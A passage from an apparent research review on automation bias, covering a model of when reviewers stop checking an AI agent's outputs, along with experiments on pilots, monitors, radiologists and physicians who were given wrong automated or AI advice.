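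The reviewer doesn't know the failure rate, so they start by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely (a uniform prior). After n sound outputs in a row, they expect a failure rate of 1/(n + 2). After ten, that is 1/12, or 8.3%, and another check is still worthwhile. After 11, it is 1/13, or 7.7%, and the reviewer stops checking. The 11 checks take 22 hours, or about three working days. Parasuraman and Manzey explained a similar decline in checking through attention and learned trust, but this reviewer is never tired or careless and stops because of the calculated failure rate.

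The calculation optimistically assumes that reviewers learn whether each output was really sound. If they know only that a check found nothing, and allow for the 37% of flaws that checks miss, they need about 18 clean checks before stopping. The calculation also ignores what they could learn about the agent from further checks, which would be a reason to continue longer.

A lucky early run can also lead reviewers to stop checking too soon. An agent that fails one time in ten is worth checking under these assumptions, but it has about a 31% chance of producing 11 sound outputs in a row at the start. Nearly a third of reviewers would therefore stop when they shouldn't, and would then get no more evidence from their own checks.

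Under Lijo's stricter standard, a worker stops checking only when the clean record gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below the level at which checking saves time. With the 7.9% threshold, that takes 37 sound outputs instead of 11. In Lijo's own example, a missed error wastes ten hours and flaws take five minutes on average to find, so the threshold is about 0.85% and the worker needs 352 sound drafts.

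Lijo also lets workers choose how long to check. As long as checking is worth doing at all, a worker who knows the true failure rate lets errors through in the same share of outputs, however good the AI is. With a 40-hour loss and τ = 2 (ignoring the time it takes to repair an error), that share is 5%. The worker checks for about 2.8 hours if the agent fails 20% of the time, and for 1.4 hours if it fails 10% of the time. A better agent therefore saves checking time but doesn't reduce the errors that get through until it fails less than 5% of the time, when the worker stops checking. This worker has no limit on total time, and checking 50 outputs for about 2.8 hours each would take 139 hours, almost seven times what the reviewer in the first model has.

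Lijo tested part of this theory on AI reviewers checking financial briefs, and they didn't adjust their effort as smoothly as it predicts. When Lijo told them the true error rate, they checked either none or all of the nine figures in 96% of reviews. When Lijo told them the error rate was 3% but it was actually 30%, a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when they knew the true rate. The experiment used one AI model whose instructions stated the costs, so it is weak evidence about people.

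### Why a sensible choice can do harm

The reviewer who stops checking after 11 outputs is being reasonable if they bear the whole 40-hour loss. Suppose instead that they bear only 10 hours, and the people who build on the result bear the other 30. Their personal threshold rises to about 32%, and they stop after two sound outputs. At that point they still expect a quarter of the outputs to fail, so a two-hour check would save everyone together about six hours. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly argues that shallow code review becomes rational, even for someone who intends to be careful, when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote.

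In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) prove a more general version. A worker decides whether to give a task to AI and how hard to check the result, while the institution has more at stake in the outcome than the worker. The worker's best choice is always to do the task by hand, to delegate and check, or to delegate without checking. A small difference in ability can move someone straight from doing the task by hand to delegating it unchecked. Some workers then become less valuable to the institution than they were without AI, although nobody in the basic model is biased or mistaken about how good the AI is. A more capable AI can make this worse by leading people who are poor at finding errors to delegate more.

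Huang and colleagues used one clinician's diagnoses in 38 cases to show how real data could fit the model. The clinician was fully correct in 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% when working with AI, while the AI alone was fully correct in 36.8%. With AI, the clinician spent about a third less time per case. The sample is far too small to establish the mechanism, and they don't claim that it does.

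Correlated errors add to the harm. The stopping calculation treats each output as a separate draw, but an agent may repeat the same mistake across many experiments. Eleven sound outputs on similar problems are then weak evidence about a new kind of problem. If a hundred laboratories use the same agent and have all stopped checking, a fault introduced by an update will go unchecked in all of them. Extra reviewers also help less if they overlook the same things. Two reviewers who each miss 37% of flaws will both miss about 14% if their misses are independent, but 37% if they miss the same ones.

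Errors that pass review can also compound in later work. In the first table, 3% of approved outputs have a flaw when the reviewer handles five outputs, and 17% do when the reviewer handles 50. If a project relies on five approved results, each with an independent chance of a flaw, the chance that at least one is flawed is about 15% at the lower workload and 61% at the higher one. The reviewer's 40-hour estimate may leave out most of this harm, because they can't know who will use the result.

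### What the model leaves out

The model fixes the number of outputs and the flaw rate in advance, but both may change when review is weak. *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) models how authors decide whether to submit to a prestigious journal. When reviewing becomes less accurate, weaker papers have a better chance of acceptance, so more authors submit. The extra load forces editors to use less accurate reviewers or to ask more of the good ones, which reduces accuracy again. Bergstrom and Gross think this loop is unlikely to end in complete collapse under reasonable model settings.

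The quality of the work can fall as well. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) assumes that once the load exceeds reviewers' capacity, the share of claims they verify equals capacity divided by load. In its model, authors split their effort between making a claim true and making it look good. As verification becomes rarer, they gain more from appearance, and beyond a certain point they do best by putting no effort into truth. If this applies to people who supervise AI agents, p will rise just as reviewers become less able to catch the flaws.

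The detection curve is also too simple. It uses one value of τ for every flaw, whether easy or hard to find. It also assumes that any reviewer with enough time will find any flaw, even a reviewer who lacks the expertise to check the work. And the model has no false alarms, so a hurried reviewer can't reject sound work by mistake.

### Review time at the patent office

Patent examination is a partial test of the claim that approvals mean less when reviewers have less time. In the United States, an examiner who can't give a reason for rejecting an application must grant the patent, just as the reviewer in the model approves whatever they can't fault. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on each application, and they are allotted less time as they rise in rank. For applications in artificial intelligence, the allotment falls from 45.1 hours at a junior grade to 23.4 at a senior one.

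Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions, using 1.4 million applications from 2002 to 2012. With less time, the same examiners searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents. In particular, they made fewer obviousness rejections, which take the longest to establish because the examiner has to combine several earlier sources. The model predicts this pattern because cutting time reduces detection proportionally more when τ is large. According to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019), Frakes and Wasserman estimated that doubling examination time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points.

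Frakes and Wasserman didn't directly count invalid patents. Some of the promotions they studied also reduce supervision, so they compared different kinds of promotion to separate the effects. In a later version, they found that the additional patents were of below-average quality, which strengthens the case.

Time is not always the main constraint. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020) describes a two-year study at a London teaching hospital in which reporting speed appeared to contribute less to radiology errors than other human and technical factors. The model allows for this when reviewers have ample time. Cutting the time spent on an output from 4τ to 3τ lowers the share of flaws found from 98% to 95%, whereas cutting it from τ to τ/4 lowers that share from 63% to 22%.

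## Experiments with pilots and automation monitors

In a simulator, unlike at the patent office, the experimenter decides when the automation fails and can count how many failures each person catches. Most of these experiments used students, and a few used professional pilots.

### Constant and variable reliability

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues gave 24 adults three flight tasks on one screen. Participants used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pumped fuel between tanks, and watched four gauges for readings that drifted out of range. A computer handled most of the gauge faults. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to press the right key before the fault cleared by itself.

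Sixteen faults occurred in each ten-minute block, and each participant completed twelve blocks over four sessions. For half the participants, the computer was equally reliable in every block, catching either 14 or 9 of the 16 faults. For the other half, it alternated between catching 14 and catching 9 from block to block.

In the 1993 journal version, participants caught about 82% of what the computer missed when its reliability varied and about 33% when its reliability was constant. The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every later block. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh describe the constant-reliability group as substantially worse after about 20 minutes.

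The gap grew partly because the variable group improved, passing 80% after the fourth block while the constant group stayed low. Both groups had detected faults well when they watched the gauges without help. The constant group therefore seems to have lost much of its vigilance soon after the computer took over, rather than gradually over the four sessions.

People did no better with the computer that missed seven faults per ten-minute block than with the one that missed two. This is hard to explain with the worked model, in which the reviewer stops checking after a long clean record, because a computer that misses seven faults per block never has such a record. But each of these subgroups had only about six people, too few to rule out a real difference.

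The experimenters had told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel while still supervising the computer, so some neglect of the gauges was due to the instructions. Both groups had the same instructions, though, and the variable group monitored better without doing worse at tracking or fuel control. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected failures very efficiently under either pattern of reliability when the gauges were their only task. In a later experiment with 12 people, moving the gauges to the centre of the screen did not help, which suggests that their position was not the main problem.

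For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched off the computer's monitoring, so every fault needed a human response. The constant group improved but still did not catch up.

### The false engine fire

Professional training did not keep pilots from being misled by a false warning. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 pilots who were used to cockpits with electronic displays in *Automation Bias* (1998). Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the trial, in which pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The experimenters reminded them beforehand that an engine fire has five indicators besides the computer's warning message. During the flight, the warning message appeared when there was no fire.

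Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. The same pilots wrote on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

About two-thirds of the pilots also remembered at least one indicator that the simulator had never shown, which may explain how they broke their own rule without noticing. A pilot who remembers a second indicator believes that they checked. Scientists could make the same mistake when they describe how carefully they reviewed an agent's experiment, so their accounts are weaker evidence than a record of what they did.

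The pilots' response to the false fire message shows how readily they followed one dramatic warning. It doesn't show how well they could tell false warnings from real ones, because measuring that would also require their response to a real fire. Shutting down an engine may also have seemed the cautious choice at the time, whatever they wrote later.

### The same events with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick directly compared students working with and without an automated aid in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), and Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives fuller figures. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each, tracking a target, signalling when they passed points on a map, and responding to gauges. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong but that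 the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Average per participant | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary events handled correctly (of 88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Unannounced events missed (of 6) | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed (of 6) | 3.92 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses overall (of 100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

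The unannounced events were identical for both groups, so the difference between 41% and 3% is strong evidence that the aid caused omission errors. There is no such comparison for commission errors, because people without the aid had no wrong instructions to follow. Only one participant followed none of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

Participants refused about 35% of the wrong instructions and failed to respond correctly to about 6% of ordinary events, a rejection difference of roughly 29 points. They used the gauges much less than they could have, though they did not follow the aid blindly.

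The aid still improved the total score. It raised the score by about 13 percentage points on ordinary events and lowered it by about 52 on events that it got wrong. At those rates, it would stop helping overall once it failed on roughly one event in five, if every mistake mattered equally and people behaved the same way at any failure rate. A laboratory could likewise produce more correct results with an agent than without one, even if its reviewers missed most of the agent's errors. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false result does compared with the benefit of a true one.

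Too much trust doesn't explain the errors well, because participants underrated the aid and followed it anyway. On average, they thought it announced events correctly about 81% of the time, when the real figure was 94%. This result fits Lee and See's view that reliance depends on more than trust. Participants who agreed more strongly that the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. But they answered after the flights, so some may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves.

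### Looking at the evidence and missing it

A student who followed a wrong instruction might have ignored the gauges, or might have read them and followed the aid anyway. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, could distinguish these cases because their software recorded which readings people opened. They trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an aid proposed a diagnosis, which participants could usually verify by opening two to four readings. To verify the most complex faults, they also had to intervene in the system and watch what happened. The instructions warned them to check the diagnosis before ordering a repair. A control group of 14 diagnosed the faults without the aid.

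The aid was right about 18 faults in a row over nearly two hours, then wrong about the next. Of the 42 people who had an aid, 18 (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis. In the control group, one person in 14 misdiagnosed the same fault.

Eleven of those 18 people had opened every reading needed to reveal the contradiction. They spent no longer on each reading than usual, whereas the people who caught the error slowed down sharply. Manzey and colleagues suspect that the 11 looked at the numbers without taking them in. They think it less likely that the 11 deliberately dismissed the evidence, because the participants knew the system well and the readings clearly contradicted the aid.

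In a second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation after the participant's decision and asked what the participant had checked and seen. The results suggested that people can follow a wrong diagnosis because they skip part of the check, see information that contradicts the diagnosis but discount it, or look at that information without noticing the contradiction.

This limits what a laboratory can learn from recording which files a reviewer opens. Eleven of the 18 people who approved the wrong diagnosis would have passed such an audit. Recording how long they spent on contradictory evidence would have been more informative, at least in a task where people normally take a few seconds per reading. When a scientist is reading a log, a long pause could equally be due to an interruption, such as a phone call.

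The proportions also vary. Manzey and colleagues summarise earlier experiments with the same simulation, in which 21% to 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of them had not checked fully. Neither kind of failure is clearly the usual one.

Participants opened about 98% of the necessary readings for the simplest faults and did 91% of the necessary checking for the most complex, a small drop in the direction that Lyell and Coiera's account predicts. People whose aid would carry out the whole repair once they approved it skipped more of the laborious steps on complex faults than people with simpler aids. They also identified faults in about 21 seconds, compared with 28 for the others, although all the aids supplied the same diagnosis. Reviewers may be similarly hasty when one click is enough to submit an agent's finished paper.

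### Accountability, partners and training

Making people answer for their decisions had mixed results as a remedy for automation bias. Mosier and colleagues found that accountability imposed by the experimenters did not significantly change the pilots' performance. When they reanalyzed the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable had double-checked more and made fewer errors. The feeling may not have caused the checking, since a careful pilot may be more likely both to feel accountable and to double-check.

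Students responded better than professional pilots to being held accountable. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported fewer errors among students whom they held accountable for overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Pilots may already feel responsible for a flight, so being held accountable in an experiment would add little. Scientists also sign their papers already, so another declaration of responsibility may influence a new assistant more than a senior author. None of the experiments described here tested either possibility.

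Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, in which one student flew and the other helped to monitor while doing multiplication problems. Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. The pairs did not do significantly better on either measure. In a companion experiment at NASA, two-person crews of professional pilots also made errors, but no pilots worked alone for comparison.

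The multiplication problems may have reduced the advantage of working in pairs, although a real co-pilot or co-author also has other work. Both students in a pair also read the same aid, so they had the same reason to stop looking at the gauges. These pairs fit the worked model's assumption that two reviewers help less when they overlook the same flaws.

The same study tested three ways of getting people to verify the aid's instructions. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, and it made no difference. Separately, some learned in ordinary training that they could verify the instructions, while others learned that they must. The stronger wording did not significantly reduce errors either.

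A third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. They followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (43%), compared with 3.84 (64%) after ordinary training, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. This is the clearest success among these remedies, but the group still followed more than two wrong instructions and missed unannounced events as often as everyone else. Training may have worked better on wrong instructions because each instruction prompts a person to check, while catching unannounced events requires them to keep looking without a prompt. The students began flying soon after their training, so the result doesn't show how long the benefit would last.

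People seem to learn more from seeing an automated aid fail than from being told that it can. In the earlier life-support experiments, people who had seen the aid fail checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had not. Manzey and colleagues followed this up with 88 engineering students, who saw the aid give either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a critical failure. Some also saw it give a wrong diagnosis at the start. Failures had a stronger effect than a run of correct diagnoses.

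It probably matters whether the person notices the failure. The constant-reliability group in the gauge experiment monitored poorly even though it had at least two failures every ten minutes. But participants overlooked most of those failures, and a missed fault disappeared after ten seconds without any sign that they had missed it. A researcher who approves a flawed paper often gets no sign of the mistake either.

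The kind of advice also matters, though the evidence conflicts. According to Manzey and colleagues, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave pilots aids for dealing with ice on the aircraft. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Compared with having no aid, both improved pilots' decisions when the aid was right and worsened them when it was wrong, but the aid that recommended an action did more harm when wrong. In their own experiment, Manzey and colleagues found no such difference in how many people accepted an aid's wrong diagnosis. Between 36% and 50% did so, depending on the aid, but with only 14 people per aid, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

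### When failures are rare

The best computer in the gauge experiment missed one fault in eight, which would be very poor for an aircraft system. Bailey and Scerbo studied much more reliable systems in *Automation-Induced Complacency for Monitoring Highly Reliable Systems* (2007). People monitored these systems less well as reliability rose, as the display became more demanding, and as trust grew. The earlier finding that the level of reliability made no difference may therefore not hold for automation that rarely fails.

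People also miss rare things when no automation is involved, a tendency psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among overlapping images of other objects, a task similar to baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. When tools were rare, they also gave up sooner on pictures where they found nothing.

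If reviewers behaved like these searchers, they would miss 35 flaws in 1,000 outputs when the agent's flaw rate was 50%, and three when it fell to 1%. The approved work would be much better, but the reviewers would be catching 70% of the flaws instead of 93%. A laboratory that still assumed the 93% detection rate would expect fewer than one missed flaw instead of three.

Wolfe and colleagues confirmed the effect in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007) and traced it mainly to a shift in the criterion, with little change in sensitivity. People had become more reluctant to say "yes", which produced more misses and fewer false alarms. Several attempts to shift the criterion back failed, but a short burst of practice with common targets and immediate feedback worked. People then kept a better criterion through a period of rare targets without feedback.

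Fleck and Mitroff offered a less worrying explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). Someone who has pressed "no target" hundreds of times may press it again out of habit and realise the mistake a moment later. When participants could correct their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) allowed corrections in a harder search that resembled baggage screening, but participants still missed many rare targets. Habitual keypresses seem to explain the effect better in simple searches than in difficult ones.

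Studies of radiologists conflict on whether they miss more abnormalities when abnormalities are rare. Gur and colleagues (2003), in *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, found no significant effect of prevalence when radiologists read chest images in which 2% to 28% of cases had a given abnormality. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted known cancers into the ordinary workload of a breast-screening clinic. The radiologists missed 30% of them there, but only 12% when they read the same cases in a session where half the patients had cancer. The two studies may differ because radiologists who know they are in an experiment expect to find something. For the same reason, a laboratory that tests its reviewers with an announced batch of seeded errors could overestimate their everyday performance.

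### Minutes, trials and sessions

The quickest measured change was in the gauge experiment, where the gap was significant in the second ten-minute block. Most of the other experiments don't show as precisely when any decline occurred. Skitka's students flew for about 67 minutes in all, and the aid's failures were spread over the eight flights, so the averages cover all the flights and don't show whether the students became less careful over time.

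In the life-support simulation, participants worked through three 40-minute blocks with a reliable aid. Over that time, they opened fewer of the readings that were merely useful but kept opening about 93% of the necessary ones. Manzey and colleagues interpret this as learning to check efficiently, though the drop in total checking could be mistaken for growing complacency. Checking of the necessary readings showed no sign of a problem before 43% of participants accepted the false diagnosis.

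These results don't support a single number of approvals after which people stop checking. Some people monitored poorly within minutes while failures were still frequent, and others kept checking for two hours, but only perfunctorily. None of the experiments followed the same people for months, the time a researcher would take to get used to an agent.

### From gauges to research results

In most of these experiments, participants had an independent source that they knew to be correct. Skitka's students could check each instruction against a gauge in seconds but still followed 65% of the wrong ones. A researcher reviewing an AI agent's work usually has no such source. The experiment's log can contradict the agent's summary, as the zeros in T10 did, but the log is not fully independent because the agent wrote the code that produced it. Reviewers also have to work out for themselves whether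 a control condition was suitable and whether a conclusion follows, and two competent reviewers may disagree.

Researchers rarely face a time limit like the ten seconds in the gauge experiment. People also monitored very well when the gauges were their only task, so a scientist who spends an uninterrupted afternoon on one paper may do better than the simulator results imply. The 11 engineering students who opened the right readings but missed the contradiction are a reason not to assume so, although they also had other tasks.

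Slow feedback is the biggest disadvantage in reviewing research. In the life-support simulation, a warning light stayed red after a wrong repair, so people discovered the error almost immediately. Noticing a failure was one of the few experiences that made people check more. Errors in research can take months to surface, so researchers will seldom notice one in time to change how they review the next result.

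Seeded errors could give reviewers some of that missing experience. The visual-search results suggest using them in short, concentrated sessions with immediate feedback, perhaps before a long run of real reviews. Those results come from spotting tools in pictures, though, and may not apply to judging experiments. The sessions would also train reviewers only on flaws that somebody had thought to plant.

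## Experiments with clinicians given wrong advice

Clinicians are more like scientific reviewers than students watching gauges are, because they have years of training and often judge evidence that two competent people could read differently. Several research teams have given clinicians wrong advice about prescriptions, scans and diagnoses.

*Automation bias*, a systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), covered research from several fields, with a focus on health care. They noted that overall performance improves with computer advice in most research, but that people often fail to recognise the new errors the advice can introduce.

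### Wrong alerts about medicines

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell and colleagues measured both the benefit of correct alerts and the harm of incorrect ones. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list included one medicine that would be dangerous for them. In three scenarios, the prescribing software warned about that medicine. In another three, it missed the dangerous medicine and warned about a safe one. In the other three, it gave no alerts, and the students knew that it wasn't checking.

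The students could use a standard drug reference throughout, and each alert linked to it. Lyell and colleagues told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and instructed them to always check the alerts and to rely on the reference if the two disagreed.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine | 49% | 8% | 78% |
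| Left out the safe medicine | 7% | 5% | 64% |

The students did worse with faulty alert software than with none. They caught 51% of the dangerous medicines when they knew no software was checking, but only 22% when the software seemed to be checking and failed to flag the danger. They overrode 36% of the wrong alerts and 8% of the correct ones, a rejection difference of about 27 points, close to that of Skitka's students.

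Software like this could still be worth having. Correct alerts prevented about 0.43 errors per scenario, and wrong ones added about 0.86. The software would therefore reduce the total number of errors if it failed in fewer than one scenario in three, assuming that students behaved the same way at any failure rate. But the errors may not be equally serious. A pharmacist rated one of the nine planted errors as potentially lethal and five as serious.

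Complexity had no effect on how much the students deferred, but the experiment was a weak test of Lyell and Coiera's theory because the extra material in the complex scenarios barely made the task harder. Those scenarios had eight medicines instead of three and 17 pieces of clinical information instead of six, yet without alerts, students missed 48% of the errors in them and 46% in the simple ones.

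Goddard and colleagues ran a better test in a later experiment, which Lyell and colleagues summarise. General practitioners chose drugs for written cases, saw the computer's advice, and could then change their answers. They were less accurate on difficult cases before seeing the advice, but difficulty had no effect on how often wrong advice led them into an error. This is a more serious problem for the theory, though advice on a difficult case isn't always hard to check.

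### Mammograms and a simulated AI

In the best-known experiment with experts, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. For each image, the radiologist chose a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

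| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Minimum rejection difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 0 points |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 6 points |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28 points |

The last column follows from the other two. When the AI was right, any radiologist who chose a different category rejected sound advice, which the inexperienced group did about 20% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the same group chose the correct category about 20% of the time, so they rejected at least that much of the bad advice. They may have rejected more, since a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and choose another wrong category. If they seldom did that, the inexperienced radiologists' agreement with the AI was almost no evidence that it was right.

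The very experienced group did better, but still got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. Its members averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Dratsch said he had expected wrong suggestions to influence radiologists, especially less experienced ones, but was surprised that they also affected the experts.

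These percentages don't predict how often radiologists would be misled in a hospital. The AI was fictional, so the researchers chose its mistakes, and a real system may fail on different images. The experiment could understate the problem, because the AI's suggestions were wrong in 30% of the main set, which may have made radiologists more suspicious than they would be of a product that seldom fails. It could also overstate the problem if the planted errors were unusually persuasive.

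The gap between the two accuracy columns is also larger than the harm from wrong advice, because it includes the help from right advice. If the inexperienced radiologists would have classified 60% of the images correctly by themselves, for example, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that avoids this problem by including an unaided baseline. Among its 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice reduced diagnostic accuracy significantly below that baseline. It therefore seems fairly certain that wrong advice lowers accuracy, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

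The radiologists had seen only ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one could appear. Because everyone saw those ten, the experiment can't show whether the correct suggestions created the deference or it was there from the start. RSNA also reports that the average time spent on each mammogram fell over the session, which could mean that the radiologists were taking less care or only that they were getting used to the software.

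AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) describes an eye-tracking experiment in which the median reader's detection of cancers fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had failed to mark the cancer. The readers' eyes also settled on these images less often and for shorter periods. These radiologists seem to have searched less, unlike Manzey's engineering students, who had opened the right readings without taking them in.

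False alarms did less damage. Diagnostic Imaging (2026), covering what appears to be the same experiment, reports that radiologists handled wrongly marked areas well, even though they spent less time looking at them. A mark gives the reader a particular place to check, which an unmarked image does not. An AI research agent's paper is usually like the unmarked image, because the agent won't point out a flaw it has overlooked.

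### Advice from language models

In some of these experiments, clinicians spend well under a minute reading a mammogram, which is less time than a scientist would normally spend on a paper. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, or about 12 minutes each. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically.

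Half the physicians could consult error-free recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, while the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Nobody had to use the advice, and everyone could also use conventional sources. Without knowing which group each physician was in, assessors scored the physicians' reasoning, including the evidence for and against each diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

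The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages include the three cases with no planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the 14-point drop in correct first choices came entirely from the other three cases, where the drop would be about 29 points. Physicians would then have been right in roughly 62% of the misleading cases. On that estimate, they usually resisted the bad advice, but it still lowered their accuracy considerably despite training and 12 minutes per case.

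The trial had no group without AI advice, so some of the difference again comes from the benefit the other group got from good advice. It also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. The trial was small, with results for 44 participants, although its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists an enrolment of 50.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, used the mistakes a real system made. Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, each based on a difficult case. In some consultations, an AI assistant listened and continuously displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. In the others, it produced suggestions that the physician couldn't see.

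The hidden suggestions make it possible to separate following an error from making the same error independently. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, physicians gave the same diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. Because the difference is only 17 percentage points, counting every match as deference would have overestimated the assistant's influence about threefold.

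The remaining 17 points could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.89 to 5.19, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight protective effect to a very large harmful one. Cusacovich and colleagues say the result suggests possible over-reliance. The assistant did help overall. Physicians included the correct diagnosis among their three answers in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it, although those without it weren't allowed to look anything up, which they could do in normal practice. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

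The 38.8% figure also matters for research. The cases were hard, and a presentation that misleads an AI may mislead a doctor in the same way. A scientist and an agent that have learned from the same literature could share a mistaken assumption, and the scientist's agreement would then be little evidence that the agent is right.

### Clinicians who make too little of good advice

Other experiments have found nearly the opposite problem. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that professional radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own reading, and so gained less from the AI than they could have. The radiologists also tended to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both came from the same image. This can make agreement between the two seem more reassuring than it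 should.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), also found little benefit from giving physicians a language model. According to Sánchez's review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those with conventional resources scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The difference between the two groups of physicians could easily be chance. Physicians can't have been routinely deferring to answers as good as those the model gave alone, or they would have scored much higher. They may not have seen such good answers, though, because a language model's output depends on what people ask it.

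These results are consistent with the experiments with wrong advice. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad will sometimes follow bad advice and sometimes reject good advice, and their general level of trust determines which mistake is more common. Lyell's students, for example, followed most of the wrong alerts but also overrode some correct ones. Telling such a person to be more sceptical would make them reject more advice of both kinds without helping them tell the two apart.

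The largest trial to look for deference took place in working hospitals. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients in western China to three groups before they saw one of 111 specialists. One group used a chatbot on their own, one used it with help from staff, and one did not use it. The chatbot asked patients about their symptoms and wrote the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests.

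Tao and colleagues reasoned that if specialists were adopting the reports, the specialists' notes should look different for patients who had used the chatbot. They trained a classifier to tell the two sets of notes apart, and it did little better than guessing. They also found no significant differences in the history, physical examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment that the specialists recorded. They call this compelling evidence that the specialists weren't directly adopting the chatbot's content.

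The result suggests that the reports didn't change the specialists' practice in any obvious way. It is much weaker evidence about wrong advice, because Tao and colleagues don't describe planting any errors. A specialist who copies a correct report may write the same note as one who works independently. If one report in 20 contained a serious mistake and specialists copied every mistake, only 5% of the notes would change, and a classifier could easily miss that.

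The chatbot's diagnoses substantially agreed with the specialists' in 66.7% of the cases that Tao and colleagues examined. Across the areas they compared, the two disagreed in 2.8% to 5.7% of cases, and in the rest the specialist had left the relevant note blank. This agreement doesn't show whether either influenced the other. It would help if researchers hid the chatbot's reports on some patients from the doctor, as with the hidden suggestions in Cusacovich's experiment.

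The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each report, and their consultations were 29% shorter when patients had used the chatbot alone. Fifteen seconds isn't long enough for much checking, but the specialists could ask the patient about the symptoms again, so they didn't have to rely on the report. A scientist reviewing an agent's experiment can't question the original evidence in a comparable way without rerunning the work.

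### Why the studies disagree

The results disagree partly because the teams measured different things. Dratsch, Lyell and Qazi knew which advice was wrong and looked at what clinicians did with it. Goh compared average scores, and Tao looked for general changes in medical notes. A clinician could follow every error of a system that seldom fails and still show no problem in average scores or notes.

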